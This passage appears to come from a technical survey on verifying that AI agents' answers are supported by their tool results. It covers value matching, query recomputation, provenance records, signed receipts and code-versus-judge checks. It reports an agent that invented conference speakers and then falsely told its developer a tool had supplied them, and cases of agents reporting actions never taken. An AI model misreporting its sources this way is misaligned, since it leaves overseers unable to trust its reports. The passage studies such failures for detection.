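If a file contains 5.7, this rule accepts "6" but rejects "6.4". *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a similar rule, but it rounds both the displayed number and the reference value to a precision set by the developer. With rounding to whole numbers, 5.7 and 6.4 both become 6, so the rule would wrongly accept an answer of 6.4% when the true figure is 5.7%.

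Some checks accept any value that is close enough. *CHI* (2026), a metric for summaries, allows a difference of 5%. This accepts "approximately 2.5 million" for 2,487,000, but it also accepts many errors. *FinGround* (2026), a system for checking financial answers, was tested on 50 false figures within 5% of the true ones, and its sensitivity fell to 71.4%. CHI would accept all 50 if the source contained the true figures. Solatorio allows a tolerance only when the answer includes a word such as "about". This seems right, because "about $85" and "$85.00" are different claims.

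Dates need a format and a time zone. "03/05/2026" means 5 March in the United States and 3 May in Britain. When an order ships at 23:30 on 4 March in London, the date in Berlin is already 5 March.

Extraction can fail too, especially with speech. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) compared a program with a language model on the same 744 checks of customer service calls, such as whether the agent had stated a particular amount. The two agreed on 99.1%. The researchers reviewed the program's disagreements with this model and a second one, and found the program right in eight cases and a model right in seven. All of the program's errors came from parsing speech, such as mistaking a postal code for a quantity or the number of payments for a number of months. The high agreement may not carry over to a general search for unsupported claims, because each check specified in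 advance what to look for.

### Invented conference speakers

Sentry's *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026) describes an agent that helped people plan a conference visit. When its developer asked about famous speakers, the agent called its only data tool, `getTracks`. The tool returned a track's ID, name, colour and description, but no speakers. The agent answered that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang would be on the main stage. It also named "Chris Hagen, Founder of Stability AI", who doesn't exist.

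When the developer asked where Altman's name had come from, the agent replied that `getTracks` had returned the speakers for each session. The trace showed a call to `getTracks`, so a check that only looked for a tool call would have passed the answer.

The developer proposed a test in which every person named in the answer must appear in "the tool output or the `speakers` table". This would have caught the invented speakers, but it doesn't separate whether the agent could have read the name in the tool output from whether the person is a listed speaker.

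| In the tool result? | In the speakers table? | Likely explanation | Sentry's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent read the name | Pass |
| No | Yes | The agent guessed or remembered a real speaker | Pass |
| Yes | No | The tool result mentions someone who isn't a speaker, such as a track's organiser | Pass |
| No | No | The agent invented the speaker | Flag |

A developer who only wants to keep false names from reaching users could match against the table alone, but has to match against the tool results alone to find out whether the agent answers from its evidence. The 5 March shipping date belongs in the second row because it is in the shop's database but not in any tool result. Storing the two results separately adds almost no overhead and lets the developer see which of the four cases occurred.

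Names are also harder to extract than amounts, because they have no fixed pattern. Searching the answer only for names in the speakers table would miss invented ones. The check therefore needs software that recognises names in ordinary text, and that software can make mistakes.

### AgentLTL's grounding rule

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested a matching rule on agents that answer questions about software. AgentLTL is a language for writing rules about traces, and its grounding rule amounts to

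$$\text{ent}(a) \subseteq \text{out}(\tau).$$

Here $\text{ent}(a)$ is the set of names, file paths and similar items in the answer $a$, and $\text{out}(\tau)$ is the set of such items in the tool results of the trace $\tau$. An answer passes if every item in $\text{ent}(a)$ is also in $\text{out}(\tau)$, and fails otherwise.

The test used 160 questions, each about which file defined a particular function or class in one of 16 open-source Python projects. The agents could list a directory's contents or open a file. Three models each answered every question twice under ordinary instructions and twice under strict ones, which told them to state only what they had read in an opened file. This produced 1,917 valid traces.

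Averaging the results for the three models and two sets of instructions gives these approximate shares:

| | Passed the grounding rule | Failed the grounding rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 1.9% | 35.7% |
| **Wrong answer** | 19.0% | 43.6% |

The agents almost never gave a correct answer that passed the rule, but this result depends on a restriction described in the appendix. The formula refers to tool results in general, but the code only counts files that the agent opened, not directory listings. If an agent sees `src/requests/api.py` in a listing and names that file without opening it, the answer fails even though the path appeared in a tool result. Under the ordinary instructions, answers failed most often because the agent hadn't opened any file, and many of these agents answered from the listings alone. The restriction therefore raises the ungrounded share, though the published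 figures don't show by how much.

The restriction makes sense for these questions because a listing shows that a file exists but not which functions it defines. But the restriction weakens Elkoussy and Perez's explanation that the agents were answering from what they had learned in training. An agent that guesses from a file name is using evidence from the run, even if that evidence isn't enough to support the answer.

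The results by popularity don't fit the memory explanation either, because models should remember popular projects best. Under the ordinary instructions, 51.3% of answers about the least popular projects were correct and ungrounded, compared with 22.9% for the most popular. (The paper's main text describes this trend the wrong way round.) Popular projects may have more files to choose from, which would make guessing harder. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that their design can't separate popularity from size.

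The rule also passed many wrong answers. Some were refusals, which pass because they contain nothing to look up. In others, the agent wrongly said the function was defined in a file it had opened. The path matched, and the rule doesn't check whether the file defines the function. The appendix's list of extracted items leaves out numbers, so an invented figure would also pass.

### The rule and a judge disagree

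Elkoussy and Perez gave the same traces to a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and asked whether the tool results supported every factual claim in the answer. The judge accepted 6.4% of the answers, and the rule accepted 20.9%. The judge and the rule gave the same verdict on 77.6% of the traces, but in most of those cases both rejected the answer. Cohen's kappa was 0.09, which means their agreement was barely better than chance.

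Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats passing the rule as "necessary but not sufficient". If so, almost every answer the judge accepted should also have passed the rule. Their own figures show otherwise. Let $x$ be the percentage of answers that passed both. The two disagreed on 22.4% of answers, so

$$(20.9 - x) + (6.4 - x) = 22.4,$$

which gives $x \approx 2.5$. The full breakdown is:

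| | Passed the rule | Failed the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepted** | 2.5% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| **Judge rejected** | 18.4% | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| **Total** | 20.9% | 79.1% | 100% |

About 62% of the answers that the judge accepted had failed the rule, so an answer didn't have to pass the rule for the judge to accept it. Only 2.5% of answers passed both, which isn't far above the 1.3% or so expected by chance if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated.

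The directory listings may explain part of the disagreement. The judge's instructions were to reject details that "do not appear in any tool result", and its input included the listings, so it could accept a path that the rule ignored. The judge could also reject an answer that named the wrong file, while the rule would pass it if the agent had opened that file. Without human labels for support, the comparison can't show whether the judge or the rule was right more often.

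Agreement also varied widely between models, which the overall figure does not show. It was above 97% for the two larger models under the ordinary instructions, because the rule and the judge both rejected nearly everything. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, it was 53.9% under the ordinary instructions and 48.0% under the strict ones.

### The right value attached to the wrong thing

Even a check that extracts and normalises names and figures perfectly makes several kinds of error. In the examples below, the tool results contain totals of $84.50 for order 1182 and $40.00 for another order, and the status "shipped".

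| Claim | Supported? | Value search |
|---|---|---|
| "Order 1182 came to $84.50" | Yes | Pass |
| "Shipping cost $84.50" | No | Pass (wrong) |
| "Your order is out for delivery" | No | Nothing to search for (missed) |
| "The two orders came to $124.50" | Yes | Flag (wrong) |

The last claim needs a calculation, which a search can't do. The third contains no amount, date or name, so the search skips it, and a paraphrase can change the meaning of a tool result without being flagged. The search can also miss small additions to a claim. In the capped archive search that Jeffries studied, a value search would have passed the false answer "exactly 20 documents", because the tool result contains the number 20.

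The second error, a real value attached to the wrong thing, can be common. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 211 numerical results in papers by AI research agents. The agents' files supported 158. Of the other 53, six had no source in the files, and 47 matched a value from a different experiment, measurement or run. In one paper, a multiplier of 1.57 matched a line that recorded how many seconds a step had taken.

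A plain search for the value accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. The researchers also changed the last digits of reported numbers to create values that were certainly wrong, and about 88% of these still matched something in the files.

An invented figure can match a number in the tool results by chance. The risk grows with the amount of text the agent reads, so it should be lower in a short customer service trace than in the trace of a research agent, which produces far more results. If the tool results contain 30 of the 90 possible two-digit numbers, an invented two-digit number has a one in three chance of matching.

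One remedy is to compare the words around the value as well. Alfaqeeh and colleagues calculate the score

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}},$$

where $C$ is the set of meaningful words near the number in the paper and $E$ is the set of words attached to the matching value in the files, such as its field name. Suppose the words attached to $84.50 are "order" and "total". The phrase "order total $84.50" scores 1, while "shipping cost $84.50" scores 0. "You paid $84.50" also scores 0, although it is a fair paraphrase, so a low score isn't evidence that a claim is false.

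The checker also scores ten slightly different numbers. It certifies a claim only if the claim's own number scores higher than all of them and passes a minimum score. This stops it from certifying a number when nearby numbers would fit just as well. It certified 85 of the 211 claims. These included 78 supported claims, about half of all the supported ones, and 7 of the 53 unsupported ones.

Given the passages that the checker had found, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the supported claims but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. Of the 129 claims that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, the checker and the model both accepted the same 52, and 51 of those were supported.

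This check is simpler when tool results have named fields. For example, a program can require $84.50 to appear in the "total" field of the record for order 1182. The hard part is working out from free text which order and field the claim refers to.

### Signed receipts and tagged claims

Basu's system, NabaOS, has the agent supply that link. Each time a tool runs, the software around the agent creates a receipt with the tool's name, the number of results, some extracted facts (such as an email's sender and subject), and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short code that changes if the text changes. The software signs the receipt with a key that the agent can't read, so the agent can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened.

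The agent then tags each claim with a receipt number and one of six categories: direct tool output, inference, comparison, external source, absence or ungrounded. Code checks each claim according to its category. For a direct claim, it compares the stated count and facts with the receipt. For an inference, it checks only that the underlying facts exist. It flags ungrounded claims as unverifiable.

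This works well for counts. If the tool returned three emails and the agent reports five, the program compares five with the receipt's result count. A plain search might miss the error because it finds a 5 elsewhere in the emails, and AgentTrustCI would miss it because it skips one-digit numbers.

Comparing the answer with the receipt matters more than signing the receipt. In Sentry's case, the call to `getTracks` was real, so a genuine receipt would have existed. A program could have caught the error only by noticing that the receipt contained no speakers. The published signature formula also leaves out the result count and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. An auditor who doubted either would have to recompute it from the original output. An ordinary log that the agent can't write to gives much the same protection against invented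 calls.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in four languages. Of these, 1,200 contained a planted error and 600 were clean.

| Method | Planted errors detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| NabaOS | 91% | 4% |
| Classifier based on features of the response | 68% | 10% |
| Similarity between claims and tool results | 52% | 18% |
| Comparing two responses to the same request | 45% | 12% |
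| Pattern matching | 35% | 8% |

NabaOS did much better than plain pattern matching, but the comparison doesn't include a judge that reads the trace, so it can't show whether receipts work better than such a judge.

The reported overall rates also don't match the results for each type of error. Each of the six types had 200 scenarios, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, which is about 87% for NabaOS and 25% for pattern matching. The gap between the two methods is large either way. Pattern matching did best on wrong counts (45%) and worst on invented sources (12%).

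The planted errors suit the system's design. Basu simulated an invented tool call by inserting a nonexistent call number, which a receipt lookup detects. Real errors may be subtler, and Basu acknowledges that the system can miss a misleading paraphrase. Facts that the software didn't extract into the receipt are also hard to check.

NabaOS also depends on the agent to supply the required tags. Models did so in about 85% to 92% of responses, and the system treats the rest as entirely ungrounded. If a developer counted those untagged responses as flagged, the false alarm rate in live use would probably be well above 4%.

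Solatorio's protocol also relies on tags. The agent tags each number with a record that specifies what the number measures, the place or thing it describes, the date and the unit. In Solatorio's example, the record gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.7%. Code compares each tagged number in the answer with its record and marks it as verified if they match, so numbers without a tag are never marked as verified.

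The code compares values but doesn't check the sentence around them. If the agent wrote "inflation was 5.7%" and attached the growth record, the number would still get the mark. The interface can display the record's details next to the number, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch.

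## Tracing numbers back to the query that produced them

A search for matching values wrongly flags correct totals, averages and other figures that an agent calculates, because no tool result contains them. Code can check these figures by repeating the calculation and comparing the result with the answer, within a stated tolerance.

If code takes the inputs from the tool results the agent received, a match shows that the claim is supported. If code instead re-runs the agent's query on the database, a match shows only that the figure agrees with the database, because the agent may never have seen the data behind it.

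### Recomputing the $1,210 total

The agent received the amount for only one of the 14 orders, so its $1,210 total is unsupported, and code can't recompute it from the tool results.

To find out whether the total is also wrong, a developer can go back to the script in the trace. Suppose it contained this query, written in SQL, the usual language for querying databases:

```sql
SELECT order_id, amount, shipped_on
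FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 7731;
```

The check keeps the same table and filter but has the database return the count and the sum:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*), SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 7731;
```

The result is 14 and 1310.00. The count matches the answer. For the total, a reasonable tolerance is half a unit of the last digit the agent gave, which is 50 cents for a figure in whole dollars:

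$$|1310.00 - 1210| = 100 > 0.50.$$

The verdict is that the total is false. The verdict would be the same if the agent had rounded to the nearest ten dollars, since the tolerance would then be $5.

The two kinds of recomputation can disagree, so it is worth storing both results:

| Script printed | Agent's total | Recomputed from the tool results | Recomputed from the database | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
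| Row count only | $1,210 | No inputs | No match | Unsupported and false |
| Row count only | $1,310 | No inputs | Match | Unsupported but true |
| All 14 amounts | $1,310 | Match | Match | Supported and true |
| All 14 amounts | $1,210 | No match | No match | Arithmetic or copying error |

The hard part is knowing which calculation to repeat. A program can't tell from the words "worth $1,210 in all" that it should add up the `amount` column. A developer can write a rule for each kind of figure, or a language model can turn the claim into a query, though this may introduce a new error. The agent can also record each calculation as it works.

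### What re-running a query needs

The check has to rerun the query on the data as they were during the agent's run. Suppose the agent correctly reported $1,310 in orders, and the customer placed another $40 order the next morning. Rerunning the query on the live data that afternoon would return $1,350, and the check would reject a correct figure. A query for "the last 30 days" can return different results later even if nobody edits a row, so the check also has to use the date of the original run.

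*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested financial agents on a frozen copy of 2,163 documents from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). When the software loads the copy, it compares a hash of the document list with the stored hash. Companies can amend their filings, so anyone who repeats the test should use this copy rather than a fresh download.

A shop's live database is harder to freeze. Some databases keep old versions of rows for a limited time and can run a query as of an earlier moment. Otherwise, the developer can copy the relevant rows during the run, or save only the query's result. A saved result is enough to catch a miscopied number, but if the query was wrong, the developer can't run a corrected query on the saved result.

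The check also needs read-only access. If an agent's script looks up an order and then refunds it, re-running the whole script would refund the order again. It is safer to extract the query and run it from an account that can't change anything. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes such a setup for an agent that answers business questions. A program first rejects any query that would change the data or the tables. Queries that pass then run on a read-only connection with a time limit, a row limit and no network access.

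The row cap can cause errors. If the checker fetched at most ten rows and added them up itself, it would get the wrong total for 14 orders. Having the database do the addition avoids this, because the result is a single row. If a query times out, the verdict should be "not checked", since a timeout is not evidence against the agent's figure.

### A faithful number from the wrong query

Re-running a query shows whether the agent reported its result correctly, but not whether it was the right query. Suppose the agent's query covers only this year's orders and returns $900, and the agent tells the customer that all their orders came to $900. Re-running the query would return $900 again, so the check would pass a false claim.

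Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DataSTORM*, assessed these two things separately. DataSTORM is a system that writes research reports from databases and web pages. The team tested it on a database of 1.6 million violent conflicts and protests, then sampled 50 numerical claims from 18 of its reports. For each claim, a team member read the SQL query and its result and answered two questions:

| Question | Yes | Unsure | No |
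|---|---|---|---|
| Does the number correctly reflect the result it cites? | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Does the query answer the question? | 94% | 6% | 0% |

All the confirmed errors arose between the cited result and the report. Five of the 50 claims gave a number that didn't correctly reflect the result they cited, and code that compares numbers is good at finding this kind of mistake. DataSTORM already used a language model to check each drafted section against its sources, and another step revised the claims it flagged. The five errors either got past that check or arose later, when the system revised and polished the text.

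The queries look very good, but the sample is small. With no confirmed errors in 50, the true rate of wrong queries could still be about 7%, even if all three unsure cases were correct. The paper doesn't report how many claims passed on both questions, but the two percentages imply that the share must be between 80% and 86%.

### NumTrace's provenance records

A check can catch more errors if it has a record of where each number came from and what it refers to. NumTrace creates one for every number it can extract from an agent's report. The record has five fields, shown here for a correct answer by Claude Opus 5.5 that ExxonMobil had total debt of $41.71 billion at the end of 2024:

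| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Two lines in the company's annual report, with 4,955 and 36,755 (in millions of dollars) |
| Stated binding (what the agent says the number refers to) | ExxonMobil's total debt at the end of 2024, in US dollars |
| Reference binding (what the source numbers refer to) | ExxonMobil's short-term and long-term debt on the same date |
| Derivation | 4,955 + 36,755 = 41,710 |
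| First visible stage of an error | None |

A *binding* records an entity, a concept, a period, a unit and a scope, such as one company or a group of companies. Code can use this record to repeat an addition of debt figures and confirm that it included the right kinds of debt.

Each number then gets three verdicts. *Value* is whether the digits match the source and the arithmetic is right. The tolerance is half a unit in the last stated digit, or a full unit if the agent writes "about". *Binding* is whether the number refers to what the agent says it does. *Support* has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this field. The cited document must be a primary filing that no later filing has replaced, and it must back both the number and its binding.

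The study focuses mainly on numbers that pass on value but fail on binding, which Zhu and colleagues call "right number, wrong account" errors. When asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 investment group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in the filings, but it is the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues asked three agents 540 questions about company accounts, executives' deferred pay and the quarterly reports in which large investment managers list their holdings.

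| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers scored | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Passed on value | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Passed on binding | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Passed on support | 92.4% | 93.2% | 78.1% |
| Right number, wrong account | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |

For each agent, 68% to 82% of the failing numbers had the right digits but the wrong meaning. The agents rarely miscopied a number or got the arithmetic wrong. They did worst on questions about groups of affiliated investment managers, where only 42% to 49% of the numbers passed on binding. They often reported one member's holding as the group's total, as with Point72. These questions covered only nine groups, so the exact rates are uncertain.

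Checking only the arithmetic would have missed many of these errors. One question was about the three largest positions of the bank Jefferies and how their values had changed over a quarter. DeepSeek subtracted $1.73 million from $245.26 million and correctly got a rise of $243.54 million. Both inputs were real, but they were for shares in Alphabet. The agent had left out the largest position, a fund worth $796.5 million.

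Comparing each number with a known correct answer would also have missed some errors of this type. In 37 of the 374 errors with a known correct figure, the agent gave exactly that figure. In one, an agent was asked about a limit in Apple's 2022 filing and correctly answered 50%, but it cited the 2024 filing, which has the same limit but isn't evidence of what the 2022 filing says.

### Errors in the checker

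NumTrace's scorer follows fixed rules, but the rules needed a lot of correction. Of the first 224 failures sampled from Claude's results, 172 were scorer errors, such as counting a refusal as a missing answer. Fixing these errors raised the share of Claude's numbers that passed on binding from 70.8% to 93.8%, with no change to its answers. A developer who builds a similar check should read a sample of the failures it flags before attributing them to the agent.

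A financial analyst then reviewed 360 numbers using the corrected scorer. After weighting for how Zhu and colleagues chose the sample, about 20% of the numbers marked as binding failures were correct, and about 5% of those that passed were wrong. Value failures were much less reliable, as the analyst judged 26 of the 31 numbers in the sample with that label to be correct. The analyst could see labels from two language models, which may have influenced some decisions.

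The value check also ignores sign and scale, so a rise reported as a fall could pass. In this test, though, the binding check caught all 20 cases where the stated direction contradicted the reference.

The biggest obstacle to using the method on live answers is the reference binding. Zhu and colleagues built their binding in advance with 216 rules, 194 of which were their own design choices. They didn't test a checker that works without reference answers. A shop has an easier task, because its database already stores each amount in a named column with an order number and a customer number. The checker would still need to connect those fields to the words in the agent's answer.

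### Making the agent record its calculations

VeriGraph, the data analysis agent from Jin and colleagues, makes that connection during the run. The agent writes Python code, and the software tracks which variables each new variable depends on. To state a fact, the agent has to call a function named `bind` with a sentence that contains a placeholder and the variable that fills it. For the customer's orders, the call could be:

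```python
bind("The customer's orders came to {total} dollars.", total=order_sum)
```

The software inserts the value and saves it, and rejects any sentence with no placeholder. It also keeps the original data files and, in order, every piece of code, so a reviewer can re-run the steps that produced the number.

A second function, `infer`, records conclusions drawn from earlier claims. In one of the paper's examples, a warehouse has 120 items in stock, sells 30 a day and has to wait six days for a delivery. The agent binds two claims, that stock will run out in four days and that this is two days before the delivery arrives. A third claim compares the warehouse's risk score with those of two other warehouses. The agent infers from these claims that this warehouse should get new stock first. A reviewer who disagrees can see whether the problem is in the data, the arithmetic or the conclusion.

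Numbers typed in by hand can get past these functions, as can misleading descriptions. In the published excerpt of the warehouse run, the agent types the stock figures into its code instead of loading them from a file. `bind` accepts any existing variable, so an agent could type `order_sum = 1210` and bind that. A stricter check would require every bound number to trace back to a file or a database result.

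On four sets of data analysis tasks, VeriGraph scored 73.7 overall, compared with 62.4 for an ordinary agent built on the same small model, Qwen3-8B. It also scored slightly higher than an ordinary agent using the much larger Claude Opus 4.5, which got 73.2. But on research reports, its content score was 3.31 out of 5, slightly below the ordinary agent's 3.39.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from recording the calculations, because VeriGraph was also trained on about 36,000 examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good runs. The choice of rewards seems to matter. When Jin and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, and not working code and valid inferences as well, the overall score fell to 65.4 and the share of supported claims fell from 87.6% to 76.5%.

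The paper reports a 14-point lead in supported claims over the strongest ordinary agent, but that is the lead over Claude Opus 4.5. The lead over GPT-5.4 is only about nine points.

Recording the calculations takes extra time, mostly on long tasks with a lot of evidence, and more of the agent's output is code. The agent needs no additional model calls to verify its work during a run. Shortening the conversation history cut the running time by 20% to 29% on three of the four sets of tasks, but lowered scores by one to two points on the two sets scored out of 100. Training the main model took roughly 480 hours of processor time on A100 chips. A developer who uses a commercial model can't train it this way and would have to rely on instructions. Jin and colleagues found that instructions alone improved support over an ordinary agent, but not as much as training did.

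### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Without such records, someone has to work out afterwards where each number came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did this in October 2026 for papers by AI research agents. They weighted their sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, and estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong thing.

The errors followed a few patterns:

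| In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the method it was compared with |
| An average over three runs | The value from a single run |
| A result of 0.1000 | A setting in a configuration file |

Re-running the code would reproduce these values and appear to confirm them. Catching the errors requires a record that identifies the experiment, measurement and run that each value came from, as NumTrace's bindings do.

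Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran their checker on 14,577 numbers from 99 papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in papers by one OpenAI agent and 63% in papers by another, but only 8% to 17% for each of the seven other agents. These shares are minimums, because the checker misses about two thirds of the numbers that have a proper source. The 76% figure is based on only four papers. Still, the gap is large, and in the labelled sample the checker was no better at recognising sound numbers from one of the OpenAI agents than from the rest.

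The benchmark's official judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as those of the second OpenAI agent, but the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in Claude's papers. The judge looked at only a few headline figures, with about 2.4 number-tracing tests per paper. The researchers examined 14 of the uncertified numbers themselves. Some had a proper source but appeared in sentences crowded with other figures. The agent had calculated others while writing the paper and hadn't saved them, so no search of its files could find them.

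This suggests that an agent should save every reported number to a file under a descriptive name, then insert it into the text from that file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this to remove most of the errors they found.

### Wrong metrics and misleading summaries

A correct calculation can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the shop had refunded $100 on one of the customer's 14 orders. The orders would total $1,310 before the refund and $1,210 after it. The agent's total would be correct under only one of these definitions, and re-running either query wouldn't show which one the customer meant.

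Companies can write their definitions down and have code enforce them. The agent in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* uses a shared set of definitions that specifies, for example, which filters each metric requires. After a query runs, a program checks whether it applied those filters and the right period, and whether the result is empty or contains impossible values. These checks and the ones made before the query runs rejected none of 140 correct queries. But 14 of the 86 answers that passed during development were wrong, and so were 8 of 24 in a later test. Both sets of checks rely on the same definitions, so both can miss an error in a definition.

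Definitions can also change within a single report. In DataSTORM's reports on conflicts, one query might measure the scale of violence by counting events and another by adding up deaths. Each can be reasonable on its own, but their results aren't comparable. Liu and colleagues added a step that looks for such differences and aligns the queries. On ten topics, it raised a consistency score assigned by GPT-5 from 0.41 to 0.55 out of 1. Many differences therefore remained, especially in how queries identified the armed groups involved.

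Correct figures can also mislead, as one of VeriGraph's example reports shows. The report describes 138,236 card payments and states that, between 8 and 10 a.m., the rate of fraud disputes is highest at 8 a.m. (6.43%). Jin and colleagues call this a fraud peak, but the rate for the whole dataset is 7.79%, so 8 a.m. is safer than average. Every number has a valid link to the code that produced it, and the claim is literally true because it covers only those hours.

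The same report gives the average card fee as 54.3%. A fee of more than half the purchase price is implausible, and the column probably stores hundredths of a percent, which would make the average about 0.54%. Re-running the code would still return 54.3, so a checker would need the column's unit from the dataset's documentation to catch the mistake.

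## Which claims to give to code and which to a judge

Code is better than a judge for checking claims with a fixed form, such as an amount or an order number, if a program can read the source and the comparison is exact or has a stated tolerance. When support depends on what the words mean, a judge is better. If nobody logged the evidence, neither can establish support, and the developer has to fix the logging first.

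*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) and the practitioner's guide *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* both advise using fixed rules wherever they exist and keeping the judge for the rest. Persuasive wording can't change a rule's result, but that result can still be wrong. *VReAct* (2026) points out that a fixed check passes any error its rule doesn't cover.

Judges can also fail to apply an exact rule they have been given. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcripts of agents' runs and the source code of the program that grades them. The program had found 27 safety violations by comparing tool calls with a list of forbidden actions, and the judge missed 12 of them. When the judge was also given the services' logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The comparison can't show which violations the program itself missed.

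The table applies the rule to the kinds of claim in the order 1182 example.

| Kind of claim | Start with | What it needs | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied value | Code | Tool results with named fields, and the order and field the claim refers to | A matching rule for each type of value | A real value attached to the wrong thing, if the code ignores the field |
| Computed figure | Code | Every input the agent received, and the formula | A rule for each calculation | A correct calculation of the wrong quantity |
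| Completed action | Code | The tool call, its inputs and its result | A list of which tool performs which action | A tool that reports success when nothing changed |
| Nothing found, or a complete list | Code for the search, a judge for the wording | A list of places to search, and any caps on results | Writing and updating the list | A place that nobody put on the list |
| Paraphrase | Judge | The text the agent received | A model call, and human labels to measure errors | Small exaggerations |
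| Motive or cause | Judge | The source's own explanation | The same | Plausible causes that no source states |
| Promise | Judge to find it, code to check it | The agent's tools and when it can run | A model call and a rule for each tool | Promises in indirect wording |
| Any claim whose evidence nobody logged | Neither | Fuller logs | Storage and protection of private data | Whether the agent had any basis for the claim |

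Code takes almost no compute to run, but someone has to write each rule and test it on real runs. Mohammadi wrote an extra rule that required tool calls in a fixed order. It caught all 50 planted uses of the wrong tool and flagged none of the scripted clean runs. It also flagged 27 of the 47 runs by a real agent that the other rules had passed, presumably because the agent didn't always follow the scripted order.

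A language model can also write the rules. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour (2026) had a model draft checking programs, then searched for the small set that best predicted whether an output was right. On tasks such as mathematics and coding, the final sets scored up to 55 F1 points higher than the first drafts. A developer should therefore test drafted rules on labelled examples before using them.

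### Code and judges on the same runs

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) compares a program with six open-weight judges on agents that work with simulated patient records. Each of 416 runs contained one planted error. The program's checks included the patient's identity, the dose and whether reported values matched the record. The judges read the full run.

| Planted error | Runs | Flagged by the program | Flagged by a majority of the judges |
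|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Ignored a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped a required laboratory check | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Reported an order it never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Misreported a value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
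| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Flagging a run if either method flagged it caught 97% of the errors. In every category except misreported values, one of the two methods caught every error, so the combination must have missed only misreported values, between 11 and 14 of the 60. Misreported values are also the errors most similar to an unsupported claim in an answer.

Some judges found these errors and passed the run anyway. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that passed a faulty run, and in nine of them the judge had written that the value contradicted the record. The judges also did worse on misreported values when they could read the agent's reasoning, with paired discrimination falling by 0.18. This is another reason to leave the agent's reasoning out of the evidence.

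The program scored 0% on wrong codes, seemingly because it had no rule for them. A program can easily compare an identifier with the right one once someone supplies it, so the score doesn't show a limit of code in general.

The study can't show how many false alarms the combination would raise in practice, because Ghafouri chose clean runs that the program had already passed. The program's false alarm rate was therefore zero by design. The individual judges flagged 1% to 14% of the clean runs. In live use, both code and judge can raise false alarms. If code wrongly flags 2% of supported answers and a judge 3%, flagging every answer that either one flags gives a false alarm rate of up to 5%.

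### Code first, then a judge

A cheaper design sends the judge only the claims that code can't settle:

1. Code extracts the values in the answer and looks for each one in the tool results.
2. It settles the claims on which its verdict is reliable.
3. The judge checks the remaining claims against the same evidence.

The second step depends on which of the code's verdicts are reliable. Programs that check mathematical answers rarely accept a wrong one but often reject a right one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct, mostly with a different notation, format or language. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) accepted every answer that the rules accepted and sent only the rest to a model. This accepted about three more of every 100 correct answers, and over 98% of accepted answers were still right.

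A plain search for values in tool results can pass unsupported claims and flag supported ones. A pass should therefore be final only if the code has also matched the record and the field. A flag should be final only if that field contains a different value, or if the evidence contains nothing from which the agent could have derived the claim.

For order 1182, code can pass the $84.50 because it matches the "total" field of the right order. It can flag 5 March because no date appears in the agent's context window. It can also flag the $1,210 if it has a rule requiring the individual amounts for any total. The judge checks the Friday delivery and the step from "14 rows" to "14 orders".

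A judge that reviews everything the rules let through will catch more but also raise more false alarms. *AgentTrust* (2026) measured this on a related problem, blocking dangerous actions by agents. Adding a judge cut the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.4% to 0.3% and raised the false alarm rate from 2.1% to 4.8%. In a follow-up, also titled *AgentTrust* (2026), the judge could overrule the rules only when it was confident. On a separate set of 630 actions, misses fell from 6.1% to 0.9% and false alarms stayed at 2.1%.

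### The judge extracts claims and code compares values

In this design, a model does the reading and a program does the comparison:

1. The model turns each claim into a record, such as order 1182, field "total", value 84.50.
2. Code finds that order and field in the tool results.
3. Code compares the two values, using the stated tolerance.

The model turns the claim "Shipping cost $84.50" into a record with the field "shipping cost". The lookup result has no such field, so the code flags the claim. A plain search would have passed it because $84.50 appears elsewhere in the result. The design still depends on the model choosing the right field.

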